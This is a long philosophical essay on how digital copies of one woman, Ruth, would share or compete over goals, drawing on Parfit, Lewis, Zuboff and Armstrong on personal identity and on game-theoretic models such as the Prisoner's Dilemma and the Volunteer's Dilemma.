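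### Are copies worse rivals than strangers?

Strangers often avoid conflict because they want different things. If two strangers rent a flat and one cares most about the large bedroom while the other cares most about the parking space, both can be happy. Two copies of Ruth both want the bedroom most, and to the same degree, so whichever copy takes the parking space gets her second choice. The same problem arises with jobs, friends and husbands. The copies are also evenly matched, so neither has reason to give up early.

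Rules that keep such rivals apart have some precedent. Itao (2024) simulated traditional societies shaped by unity among siblings, ties between in-laws and sexual rivalry. Clans that exchanged mates in cycles emerged without anyone designing them. If copies of one woman formed a clan, their identical taste in men might soon lead them to want a similar rule.

Envy could also be worse between copies. In a story by Ulrich, a man's robotic copy goes on a space adventure that the man's own body would not survive, and later gains every pleasure of human life with none of the weaknesses. The man keeps telling himself to be happy because the copy is "still just you", but as he grows frail he feels cheated, and a stranger's good fortune would probably have troubled him less.

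Still, a copy loses less when the other copy wins than when a stranger does. If a stranger becomes head of department, number theory may lose its funding, whereas the other Ruth would protect it. If Daniel remarries, his new wife may not care much for Maya, but the other Ruth already loves her. A copy is therefore both an unusually close rival for these roles and an unusually good substitute in them. Whether the rivalry or the substitution matters more depends on why Ruth wanted the role. Parfit remarks that if he most wanted to write a certain book, both people who resulted from his division would want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. If he mainly wanted the book to exist, it would be enough for one of them to write it.

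He also gives a case where division helps. If he strongly wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each resulting person could take one career, and each would be glad when the other succeeded, as parents are when their children succeed. This works because he wanted both careers. Division wouldn't help if he were torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, because the person assigned the duty would be just as torn and would ask why it had to be him.

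When the copies want the same thing, they can try sharing it. CARTA describes women in Tibet and parts of India who may marry several brothers, which keeps the family's limited farmland together. This shows that people can share a spouse and an estate where custom supports it, though the brothers may still feel jealous. Taking turns works for a house or for a headship with fixed terms, but it doesn't satisfy a copy who wants to be the only one to have it.

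Duplicating a contested good works best when any instance will do. A virtual house is easy to copy, and neither Ruth needs to care which one she lives in. Duplicating her daughter Maya would be different, even setting aside whether anyone should copy a child. Each Ruth could raise a daughter, so they would no longer compete over who raises Maya. But "my daughter" would refer to a different girl for each Ruth, so they would no longer share the goal "that my daughter thrive". If a good school then had one place left, each Ruth would want it for her own daughter.

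### Children and friends who come later

New attachments have the same effect without any further copying. Suppose some years later the first copy has or adopts a son, Leo, and the second has or adopts a daughter, Nina. Both copies still want the best for Maya, but each also has a child of her own whom the other regards as a nephew or niece. New friends divide them in the same way, usually with less at stake.

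Parfit shows how parents in this position can serve their own children badly. Suppose each copy has one evening a week to help a child with mathematics, and that children learn more from an aunt than from their mother, perhaps because they argue less with her. An evening with their mother is worth 2 to a child, and one with their aunt is worth 3.

| | Second copy helps Nina | Second copy helps Leo |
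|---|---|---|
| **First copy helps Leo** | Leo 2, Nina 2 | Leo 5, Nina 0 |
| **First copy helps Nina** | Leo 0, Nina 5 | Leo 3, Nina 3 |

Leo and Nina each get 2 more if their own mother helps them, whatever the other copy does. So if each mother does what is best for her own child, both children get 2 when they could have had 3, even though neither mother is being selfish. Parfit has a name for moral theories with this defect, which Adams (1989) quotes along with its definition. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, whenever everyone succeeds in following it, each person is certain to end up further from the aims it sets her than if nobody had succeeded. This problem could not arise over Maya, because both copies would choose whatever evenings were best for her.

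It makes no difference if the mother insists on doing the helping herself. In another of Parfit's cases, each parent can either enable himself to give his own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give her child a greater benefit. The second copy cannot be Leo's mother for an evening, but she could take the first copy's night shift so that Leo's mother can be at home. If each copy considers only her own time with her child, both may end up with less of it.

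With many copies, the problem becomes one of public goods. Suppose ten Ruths have one child each. A Ruth who gives £3,000 to a common school takes it from what she would have spent on her own child, and every £3,000 given is worth £1,000 to each of the ten children. If only one Ruth gives, her child is £2,000 worse off than if nobody had. If three give, their children break even, and if four give, their children gain £1,000 each. Parfit proposes that each parent ought to contribute if she believes that enough parents will do so for the contributors' children to gain, which here means at least four. He adds that love for one's own child is not enough to make parents contribute, because even when all the others give, each mother's own gift takes £3,000 from her child and returns only £1,000.

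A Ruth might reply that she did nothing wrong by putting her child first, so the poor result is no objection to her morality. Parfit answers that this assumes putting her child first was right, which is the question at issue. He makes an exception for love. If two strangers could each save either one of their own children or three of the other's, both might be unable to abandon their own, and two children would live where six could have. He still thinks it better on the whole that parents love their children this way.

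*The Special Obligations Objection* describes Robert Goodin's different view of such duties. He thinks everyone has a general duty to see that children are cared for, and society assigns particular children to particular parents because that works better than having everyone meddle. Copies who thought of Leo and Nina this way would share the aim that both children do well, and could swap evenings without misgivings. I suspect few mothers think of their own children this way, but the copies could still use the idea when drawing up the timetable.

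### One household

Suppose Ruth died during the scan, leaving Daniel, Maya, a six-year-old son called Tom, and her £300,000 house. Two copies of her wake up, each with a robotic body capable of doing the school run. Neither has formed any new attachments yet.

| Each copy's goal | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That Maya and Tom thrive | Shared | Both mean the same children |
| That Daniel be happy | Shared | Both mean the same man |
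| That I have time with the children | Divisible | They can share out the hours |
| That I be the one Maya runs to when she is hurt | Rival | Maya runs to one person first |
| That I have Daniel's company | Divisible | He can divide his week, if he is willing |
| That I be the only woman Daniel loves | Rival | At most one copy can be |
| That I have the value of the house | Divisible | They can sell it and split the money |
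| That I live in the house as its only Ruth | Rival | It stops being true if both move in |
| That I keep Ruth's university post | Rival | Divisible if the university allows a job-share |

Some of this is easy to divide. Ruth used to read to each of the two children every night, which made fourteen bedtimes a week. If the copies take one child each and swap every night, each copy gets seven bedtimes a week and both children are still read to every night.

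Deciding where the copies should live is harder. Suppose they both conclude, from the same evidence, that Maya and Tom need one mother at home and can see the other at weekends, but each wants to be the one at home. On the first morning they are equally good mothers, so considering the children's welfare cannot settle who stays, though a coin toss could.

If the copies put off the coin toss, Maya and Tom will settle down with whichever one is at home, and after a month replacing her would upset them. She could then truthfully say that she should stay for the children's sake. Both copies can foresee this, so each has a reason to move in quickly, and they can compete to be the mother while claiming to act for the children's good. The toss would harm the children least if the copies made it before either moved in.

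Daniel may not accept the result of the toss. If he can't bear to live with a copy of his dead wife, both copies have a reason to live elsewhere, but also a reason to stay near the children. If he can, the copy who loses the toss will lose most of the things in the table that only one of them can have, and half the value of the house may seem poor compensation. The winner could offer her more than half, along with the university post. The winner can judge well what would be enough, since that morning she would have wanted the same.

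## How a person's idea of "me" changes which goals split

In the tests so far, "me" has mostly meant one running copy, but Ruth could have meant something broader. Suppose the computer's owner will keep only one of her two copies running after Friday. If the copies don't mind which one is kept, they can toss a coin and get back to work. Whether they mind depends on what they count as surviving, and philosophers have never agreed about that.

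### What it takes to survive

The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each of us is a human animal and lasts exactly as long as that animal does, whatever happens to our memories. Armstrong cites Olson's 1997 work for what he calls the brute-physical view. If Olson is right, and Ruth's body is still asleep upstairs, then Ruth is upstairs, and the night before she had no self-interested reason to care how the emulations would fare. The emulations have no animal bodies, so a copy who inherits Ruth's attachment to her body has to attach it to something else, most likely the machine she runs on. She then wouldn't care about the other copy's machine. She might also refuse a transfer to a faster computer, because she would believe that she would die and a new copy would start up elsewhere.

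Parfit thought bodies mattered much less, and argued for this by imagining that he divides. His body is fatally injured, and surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers' healthy bodies. Two people wake up, each with his character and memories. If only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that Parfit had survived with it, and it would be strange if he died because the other half survived too. Yet he cannot be both, since they are two different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that he would be neither, and that this would not matter, because his relation to each would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival.

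Parfit's Relation R consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ruth at eighty may remember nothing she did at eight, but day-to-day psychological links still connect her to her younger self. Parfit's Branch Line case, in which a dying man talks to his Replica on Mars, is part of the same argument. According to Moore and Gottlieb's summary in *Never forget where you came from*, the Replica is not the man, but the man has just as much reason for special concern about the Replica as about himself.

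Lewis replied in 1976 that we can accept all this and still say that identity matters. On his account, a person is a whole life made up of brief stages, with Relation R linking every stage to every other. When someone divides, two such lives share their early stages, like two roads that run together before they fork. The woman who went to bed as Ruth was therefore two people all along, although anyone counting people that evening would have counted one. Both of them had the thought "let me survive". Lewis later suggested that such a wish has to be plural, and that its weaker form comes true if at least one of the two survives. After the division, though, each copy can have a singular wish about her own life, and the two wishes conflict on Friday.

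Zuboff gives the most sweeping answer in *One Self*, where he argues that we are all the same person. He imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time. No single swap seems to move you to the other end of the table. But the result is the same as if he had switched the whole brains, and in that case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one subject, present in both brains, just as *Huckleberry Finn* is one novel however many copies a bookshop has.

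That covers only brains with matching experiences, and Ruth's copies stop matching within seconds of waking. Zuboff also argues that different experiences don't make different subjects. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell fertilised the egg in every generation of your ancestors, which from your point of view is an incredible coincidence. If any conscious being would have been you, no luck was needed. He compares this to finding a thousand coins lying heads up and inferring that they are double-headed. A sceptic may reply that a lottery winner could use the same reasoning to conclude that every ticket won. The lottery comparison is not quite fair, since losers can check their tickets but people who were never conceived can't observe anything. Still, it shows that the argument depends heavily on whether "I exist" is evidence in the way that a row of heads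 is.

If Zuboff is right, self-interest extends to all conscious organisms, so perfectly selfish copies would share every goal with each other and with the owner of the computer. He accepts that each separate field of awareness falsely seems to be the whole of one's experience. A copy who believed him would still feel only her own toothache, so she would find it hard to treat anyone else's pain as hers.

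Copies can also share the goal of survival if they hold the much more modest view that it is enough for some copy to survive. Wei Dai reports this intuition in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical simulations of our world run on separate servers, and the organisation that pays for them has nearly run out of money. It can keep one copy for certain, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 percent chance of losing everything. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Dai prefers the certain copy, and guesses that most people would, because the extra ones seem to add little once one is safe. Copies of Ruth who felt this way about themselves would agree on how to rank outcomes and gambles involving their survival, but they could still disagree about which of them gets the pleasant afternoon.

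| What "I" covers | Whose future counts for Ruth the evening before | Whose future counts for the first copy next morning | "That I survive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body or machine | The woman upstairs | The first copy's | Splits |
| Anyone joined to me by Relation R | Both copies' | The first copy's | Splits |
| One of two overlapping lives | Both copies' | The first copy's | Splits |
| Any continuing Ruth | Either copy's will do | Either copy's will do | Shared |
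| The one subject of all experience | Everybody's | Everybody's | Shared |

### Before copying and after it

In the second and third rows of the table, Ruth cares about both copies in the evening but only one of them by morning. Dai gives a simple version of this change in a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies are its future. But the copy takes the one unit for itself because it is also an egoist.

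Ruth would also have chosen the three years for the second copy if the owner had made his offer over dinner. "The people who will continue from me" included both copies then, but when the first copy says it at breakfast, it refers only to that copy's own later life.

People easily confuse these two kinds of concern. Roko (2010) tried to show in *MWI, copies and probability* that physics gives us a strong reason to care about our copies. MWI is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe with its own version of you. Suppose someone throws a grenade at you that explodes in half the branches, and you get $100 in the rest. Most people would object, so they seem to care already about versions of themselves they will never meet.

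A commenter called AlephNeil pointed out that refusing the grenade shows only that the person before the explosion cares about the later versions, not that the later versions care about each other. Another commenter added that we would refuse it just as firmly if a coin toss decided the outcome and no copies existed. Several readers said that they would stop caring about their copies after the split. One, Dre, cared about future selves but not parallel ones, and thought that considering parallel ones "just sounds like daydreaming". Another compared worrying about a parallel copy to worrying about a toothache he had had a year ago.

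### Does Parfit's view cover copy-siblings?

Ruth had as much reason to care about the second copy as about her own ordinary future. The first copy inherited Ruth's reasons along with everything else, so extending Parfit's argument may seem to show that the first copy should care about the second too.

But the links in Relation R run from earlier to later. The second copy will never remember the first copy's morning, and she won't carry out a plan the first copy made at breakfast unless somebody tells her about it. Everything they have in common came from Ruth. The copies would be continuous with each other if Relation R allowed chains that run back from the first copy to Ruth and then forward to the second. But nothing the first copy thinks or feels today would pass along such a chain, and Relation R looked like survival because it passed thoughts and feelings along.

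Shulman describes a case that somewhat challenges this. He writes that people who stress psychological similarity might think being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than waking after a night of carousing with no memory of it. Ruth, for example, is at a party at midnight and is sure to forget the whole evening. She still dreads the hangover, even though the woman who has it won't remember being at the party. If Ruth can care about that woman, it is unclear why she couldn't also care about a new copy started from last night's saved state.

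The two cases differ if we imagine her hitting her head at midnight and becoming permanently bad-tempered. The woman with the hangover would be bad-tempered too, because her character comes from the brain that was at the party. If the first copy suffered an equivalent fault at midnight, the replacement would still be sweet-natured. Two people who both say they agree with Parfit may therefore see the replacement differently. Someone who cares about what develops from her present state can dread the hangover and still regard the replacement as another person. Someone who cares only about similarity has no such reason to tell them apart, and can face deletion calmly.

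His view does support a general softening of self-interest. Moore and Gottlieb distinguish a Moderate View, that Relation R justifies our special concern for our own future, from an Extreme View, that nothing justifies it. Even on the Moderate View, the relation weakens over a lifetime, and shared memories and feelings give us somewhat similar ties to other people. We should therefore distinguish less sharply between ourselves and others than we usually do. A copy who took this seriously would be kinder to everyone, and perhaps kindest to the other copy. On the Extreme View, she could not justify preferring her one year to the other copy's three, though she might still prefer it.

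### Growing apart

How much copies should care about each other over time depends on why they cared in the first place. It seems natural for them to care just after copying, when they are more alike than any two people have ever been, and to care less as their memories diverge.

Suppose the machine copied Ruth at thirty-five. The two copies share nearly all their memories and opinions, but the first copy may share few of hers with the woman she will be at eighty. If she cares about people in proportion to how much they resemble her, she should put the other copy's next year ahead of her own old age. I doubt that many people would accept this. They would say they care about their older selves because they will become them. But that reason doesn't depend on resemblance and never applied to the other copy, so the copies have no concern for each other that could fade as they diverge.

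Parfit thought that concern could reasonably weaken as connectedness weakens within a single life. In his Combined Spectrum, scientists replace more and more of a person's cells until the result is somebody else entirely, in his example Greta Garbo. Somewhere in the middle, whether the resulting person is still the original becomes an empty question. Ordinary ageing is less drastic, but it also changes a person by degrees. So on the evening before copying, Ruth could reasonably care less about the copies' distant years than about next week. If both copies changed at the same rate, she would have no reason to discount one faster than the other.

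As the copies grow apart, more is lost when one of them stops. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines a teleporter that makes fifty copies of him for safety and destroys forty-nine once one has arrived. He doesn't count this as forty-nine killings, because the spare copies matter only to the extent that they hold different information. He adds that minds separate by degrees, and faster when their experiences differ more. On this view, a Ruth deleted ten minutes after waking loses ten minutes, while a Ruth deleted a year later loses a year of friendships and half-finished work that the other copy cannot take up. Because the loss grows, the copies might well refuse on the fiftieth Friday to toss the coin they would have tossed happily on the first.

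The philosopher Nick Bostrom would reject the discount even at the start. Another reader quotes him as finding it implausible that torturing somebody becomes less wrong because an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state exists somewhere. If duplicates count in full from the start, deleting one after ten minutes is as bad as deleting anyone else with the same future ahead of her.

### What people say about duplicates

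Surveys of professional philosophers give some idea of how opinion divides, though none asked about copy-siblings. The usual question involves a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. *Who Are You?* (Carroll 2009) reported the 2009 figures below, and the 2020 figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The "other" column includes people who declined to choose.

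| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% | 931 |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |

Shulman cited the 2009 result as a sign of willingness to take a broad view of survival. In 2020 "death" was ahead, but PhilPeople warns against inferring a trend from the two totals because the surveys covered different populations. Its proper comparisons use only figures from similar departments, the same departments or the same people.

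The uploading question is closer to Ruth's situation, since it concerns a digital emulation that replaces the brain. About twice as many philosophers considered uploading a form of death as considered it a form of survival. That is a little surprising, because 43.7 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity in the same survey and only 19.1 percent a biological one. Some of those who chose death may doubt that an emulation would have a mind. Only 39.2 percent of those who answered another question accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious.

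In all of these questions, the original is gone and there is one successor. Shulman notes that the 2009 survey is about descendants. A philosopher who answers "survival" has told us how she might regard a copy made from her tomorrow, but not how two such copies would divide a year of running time.

Roko came closer to asking about copies in a June 2010 poll on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He asked readers how valuable it would be to create extra copies of themselves, each in its own computational world, identical to this one and with no contact between the worlds. He also asked whether they would spend a day, a month or a year digging a trench with a pickaxe in exchange for one such copy. Roko took the answers to show that most people find it counter-intuitive to care about copies.

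This is weak evidence. The respondents were forum readers who chose to take part. One complained that there was no way to say that an extra copy would be bad, and another voted before noticing that the copies could not interact. The biggest problem is that Roko asked about creating copies, and people can decline to create someone they would treat well once she existed, as parents do when they want no more children. One of Roko's readers, for example, said he had only a mild preference for having copies but a stronger one that nobody torture them.

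Armstrong points out that duplication played no part in our evolutionary history, so we should not expect to have good intuitions about it. Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of self-concern neither supports nor undermines the claim that such concern is justified, but that it does defeat the argument that the concern must be justified because everybody has it. Moore and Gottlieb defend common sense by replying that a theory of rational concern might be good enough if it worked for everything that happens in real lives, even if it didn't handle science fiction. That seems fair for most purposes, but it doesn't help a person who is deciding how to treat her copy.

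### Is selfishness unstable?

Armstrong claims in a footnote to his paper that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to do so.

Armstrong arrives at the instability claim after finding two definitions of selfishness that agree in ordinary life, where there is only one candidate for being oneself, but differ for copies. While both copies are running, neither definition gives the other copy any weight. But suppose the machine had started only the second copy. A physically selfish first copy gives that world no value, since she isn't in it. A psychologically selfish one values it as she would her own life, because someone just like her is living it. The psychologically selfish copy is therefore content for the other to live instead of her, but indifferent to the other living alongside her, although the other copy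 is the same in both cases. The two definitions also lead to different bets, which is why Armstrong needed them.

That makes "selfish" an incomplete description. Whether selfish preferences are unstable depends on who would want to change them and when. In the evening, a Ruth who counts both copies as her future has a motive to change, because she can foresee that one copy will take one unit of pleasure and deny the other copy two units. By morning, the first copy no longer has that motive. If she made herself care equally about the other, she would give up her unit and, by her present values, get nothing for it. A Ruth who identifies with her body has no such motive even in the evening, since only the woman upstairs is her future. So Armstrong's claim seems right about people who expect to continue as several copies, until they are copied, but too strong about selfish agents in general.

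Dai's essay suggests why a human copy might still have second thoughts. One of his designs for a selfish agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Ruth's copies behaved rather like this when they opened their doors and read their numbers. He argues that an artificial agent of this kind would freeze its values to protect them from further change. A person might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to care as she did before she looked. Dai doesn't claim to know which she should do, but a copy could reasonably be embarrassed to notice that she had stopped caring about somebody else's three years because of a number on a door.

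Armstrong argues that we should start from what a person wants and infer a useful concept of identity from that, whereas philosophers first settle who she is and then deduce what she would selfishly want. The resulting concept may differ from one agent to another. This explains why more facts often fail to settle the argument, since two people can agree on every detail of what a scanner does and still disagree about whether to step into it.

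Taken literally, though, the inference from self-concern to identity fails once someone is copied. In the evening, Ruth cares about each copy as herself, but in the morning the first copy does not care about the second that way. If self-concern fixed identity, Ruth would be both copies, yet the first copy would not be the second, which is impossible. Armstrong could answer that he wants a useful concept, not a logically strict one. That brings him close to Parfit, who kept identity as it was and denied that it mattered. Ruth would also give her life for Maya, and we don't infer that she is Maya. To rule out Maya, we have to separate self-concern from love, and it is hard to see how to do that without some prior idea of who Ruth is.

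Preferences also sometimes follow beliefs about identity. A copy who thinks that a transfer to another machine would kill her will refuse to go. If she then reads Parfit, becomes convinced that nothing important would be lost, and agrees to the transfer, it is natural to say that her preference changed because she changed her mind about survival.

Armstrong's order is still more practical for predicting whether two copies will fight over who continues on Friday, because people's theories of identity are a poor guide to what they will accept. A copy may sincerely believe that it doesn't matter which Ruth continues, then find on Thursday night that she very much wants to be the one. The owner could ask each copy how much of this week's running time she would give up to be the one who continues. If neither would give up any, the copies have no conflict over survival.

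## How large the conflict between copies is, and how it grows

The owner can use a similar offer to measure how much one copy cares about the other. He asks her how much of her own running time she would give up so that the other copy could have four more hours. If she would give up one hour and no more, she values an hour of the other's time at a quarter of an hour of her own. Call this ratio the weight s. If the first copy gets x₁ hours and the second gets x₂, they value the outcome at

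x₁ + s · x₂ for the first copy, and x₂ + s · x₁ for the second.

A selfish copy has s = 0 and a copy-altruistic one has s = 1. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* allows the same kind of ratio to be negative, which would describe a copy so envious that she would accept a loss to make the other worse off.

Subtracting one value from the other gives (1 − s)(x₁ − x₂), so the copies disagree most about unequal outcomes and stop disagreeing when s reaches 1. The difference shrinks steadily as s rises, but a copy's vote can switch abruptly. In the choice between one year for the first copy and three for the second, the first copy compares 1 with 3s, so she votes for her own year until s passes 1/3 and then votes for the second copy's three years.

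### Two Ruths in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the owner gives the copies a joint job, puts them in separate rooms and rewards them with hours of running time. If both work, each gets three hours. If one works while the other idles, the idler gets five and the worker gets none. If both idle, each gets one. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with working as cooperation and idling as defection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod chose these payoffs for his tournaments, and according to *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) they are standard in much of the literature.

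A selfish copy does better by idling whatever the other does, since she gets five hours instead of three, or one instead of none. Two selfish copies therefore end up with one hour each when they could have had three. With weight s, each copy values the four outcomes like this:

| | The other works | The other idles |
|---|---|---|
| **She works** | 3 + 3s | 5s |
| **She idles** | 5 | 1 + s |

If the other copy works, she prefers to work when 3 + 3s > 5, which means s > 2/3. If the other copy idles, she prefers to work when 5s > 1 + s, which means s > 1/4. So whatever the other copy does, she does better by idling when s < 1/4 and by working when s > 2/3.

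At intermediate values of s, each copy wants to do the opposite of the other, so they agree that somebody should work but disagree about who. At s = 1/2, a copy who expects the other to work would rather idle (5 against 4.5), and one who expects the other to idle would rather work (2.5 against 1.5). Game theorists call this Chicken, or the Snowdrift game. The second name comes from a story about two drivers stopped by a snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other shovelled but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

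Because the copies are evenly matched, each may have to choose at random whether to work. If s is the weight each gives the other's interests relative to her own, neither can gain by changing her odds when each works with probability (4s − 1)/(1 + s). At s = 1/2, that probability is two thirds, so both idle one time in nine and each copy averages about 2.6 hours. This much concern for each other recovers most of what two selfish copies would lose.

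The two thresholds differ because the ratio of the idler's gain to the other copy's loss depends on what the other copy does. If the other copy works, the idler gains two hours and the other loses three. If the other copy idles too, the idler gains one hour and the other loses four. In a donation game, where one player gives up a fixed amount to give another a fixed benefit, this ratio never changes, so there is only one threshold. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games*, a paper on modelling altruism between relatives, raises the question of whether Axelrod's payoffs fit that pattern. They don't, because 5 + 0 does not equal 3 + 1. The version of the dilemma in Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) uses 4 instead of 5 and does fit, so both thresholds become a third and the middle band disappears.

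Copies start with the same s but may not keep it. If the first copy stays at one half while the second becomes completely selfish, the second will idle whatever the first does, and the first, foreseeing this, will work. The more generous copy gets nothing and the other gets five hours. In the evolutionary model of the Snowdrift game in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), selfish players can likewise consistently exploit players who care a lot about others, while players who care little lose out when they confront each other.

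The thresholds also depend on how the copies value an hour. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calculates them from the logarithms of the payoffs, so that doubling somebody's hours always counts for the same amount. Suppose each Ruth values time this way and already has one hour, so that the possible totals are six, four, two and one. Working is then the better choice above s = 0.29 if the other copy works, but only above s = 0.63 if the other idles. This reverses the order of the thresholds, because idling while the other copy works now cuts the worker from four hours to one, a heavy loss, and only raises the idler from four to six. Between the two thresholds, each copy wants to do the same as the other. At s = 1/2, for example, the copies would both work if they trusted each other and both idle if they didn't.

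### When one volunteer is enough

A copy that idles in the dilemma takes hours away from the other copy. But copies can let each other down even when they want the same result and nobody gains from its failure, if achieving it requires a sacrifice from whoever acts. Suppose an application for a malaria grant is due in the morning, and somebody has to stay up all night to finish it. All the copies want the grant, but each also has an indexical wish to get some sleep.

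Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced this problem. One volunteer secures a benefit b for everyone at a private cost c, which is smaller than b. If two people volunteer, one of them has wasted her night. Say there are n selfish copies, who choose independently, and each leaves the job to the others with probability g. A copy who volunteers gets b − c for certain. A copy who goes to bed gets b unless all n − 1 others have gone to bed too, so on average she gets b(1 − gⁿ⁻¹). The odds settle where the two options are equally good, because otherwise every copy would switch to the better one. That gives

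gⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody volunteers is gⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If staying up is half as bad for a copy as the grant is good for her, two copies miss the deadline 25 percent of the time and a hundred copies miss it about 50 percent of the time. Adding copies makes failure more likely because each relies more on the others, and her chance of volunteering falls from 50 percent to 0.7 percent. With b = 10 and c = 5, a hundred copies get 500 units in total on average, the same as if all of them had stayed up, whereas they would have gotten 995 if only one had.

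Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, extended the calculation to relatives, with genetic relatedness in the place of s. A volunteer now also counts the benefit to the n − 1 others, so c/b becomes c/(b(1 + s(n − 1))). For a cost of half the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is:

| Copies | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
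| 2 | 25.0% | 20.7% | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 26.9% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 46.3% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

If each copy cares even slightly about the others, adding copies to a large group makes failure less likely instead of more likely. At s = 0.1, failure is most likely with four copies and becomes rarer beyond that, because so many others would suffer from it.

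Real people volunteer more than the selfish formula predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once, for a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In a group of about a hundred, 21 percent volunteered, though the prediction was under 1 percent. All sixteen groups of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, but they had far more than they needed. In that group of about a hundred, about 22 people each paid 5 euros when one volunteer would have been enough.

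This is less encouraging for copies than for strangers. Some of those 22 may have volunteered because they were more generous than the people around them. A hundred copies of one woman would start out equally generous, so they might all stay up or all go to bed.

### Olson and the 12,000 Ruths

Unlike a volunteer for the grant application, a copy who joins the campaign for a law against deletion cannot be sure that her work will secure it. This is part of the reason Olson expected large groups to struggle. Sotala explains that small groups often do better because they can enforce cooperation more easily and because one member may be big enough to pay for everybody. For example, a large company may lobby for a law that helps its whole industry because its own share of the gain covers nearly the full cost, and the smaller firms benefit without contributing. Until one of them became rich, copies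 of one person would resemble an industry made up entirely of small firms.

Suppose the law is worth 100 free days to each of 12,000 copies, and one day's campaigning raises its chances by one in 10,000. A selfish copy won't campaign, because she would spend a day to gain a hundredth of a day. But her work is also worth a hundredth of a day to each of the 11,999 others, or about 120 days in total. She will campaign if s, the weight she gives another copy's days relative to her own, is above roughly 0.008. Perfectly selfish copies are therefore very unlikely to solve Olson's collective action problem, but a concern for each other too weak to matter between two people would be enough to solve it.

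That assumes she cares separately about every copy. She may instead have a limited amount of concern to divide among them, so that each gets less as their number grows. If her concern for all the others together only equals her concern for herself, the day's work is worth two hundredths of a day to her and she stays at home. In the grant example, the same limit would raise the chance of failure from 6 percent with two copies to 25 percent with a hundred. Wei Dai's intuition about the hundred servers, that extra copies add little once one is safe, suggests that some people's concern levels off in this way.

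The weight people must put on the total also depends on whether each contribution is diluted as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, calculated how much people must care about the total for the best joint outcome to be stable. They add a fraction α of everyone's combined payoff to each player's own and find the smallest α at which nobody gains by departing from that outcome. The weight used here is s = α/(1 + α). In their Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, cooperating costs c and gives b to each of the others, so the required weight is c/(b(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows. In their public goods game, players pay into a pot that a central authority multiplies and divides equally, so each person's share of a given contribution shrinks as the group grows. If the authority doubles the pot, three players need a weight of 1/4 and a hundred need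 almost 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to the ten mothers deciding whether to fund a common school. If a mother gives, her own child loses £2,000 and the nine cousins gain £9,000 between them. She gives if she values a pound for a niece or nephew at least 2/9 as much as a pound for her own child.

For some games, including the Tragedy of the Commons, Apt and Schäfer find that α is infinite, so no weight short of 1 makes the best outcome stable. A smaller weight can still bring copies close to that outcome. Suppose copies share a machine that slows down as they use more of it. A copy who takes a share x gets x(1 − X), where X is everyone's total use. Two selfish copies overuse the machine but still get 89 percent of the best possible total, whereas a hundred selfish copies get only 4 percent. With s = 1/2, the hundred get 89 percent, and with s = 0.9 they get more than 99 percent.

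### Almost the same goal

Copies whose goals nearly match can still fall well short of the best result, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two AI agents together provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part was the worse one, or 2 if the two parts were equal. Two copies writing halves of a malaria report would be in the same position if the one who wrote the worse half got the evening off.

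If both agents choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but either could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same reasoning applies at every level down to 0, where each agent gets 2 and cannot gain by doing better work alone. Both choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small compared with the quality the agents stand to lose, but they still end up at 0.

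So the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to the damage. What matters is how a copy's private gain at each step compares with the harm to the other. Dropping from 7 to 6 gains one agent a single unit and costs the other three, so a weight of a third is enough to keep both at 7. (Apt and Schäfer's formula for this game, which economists call the Traveler's Dilemma, gives the same threshold.)

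### Values that change after copying

All of these calculations use the values that the copies woke up with. Shulman allows that different experiences may change those values. Such changes could affect s as the copies become less alike, and could also make them disagree about goals that don't refer to themselves.

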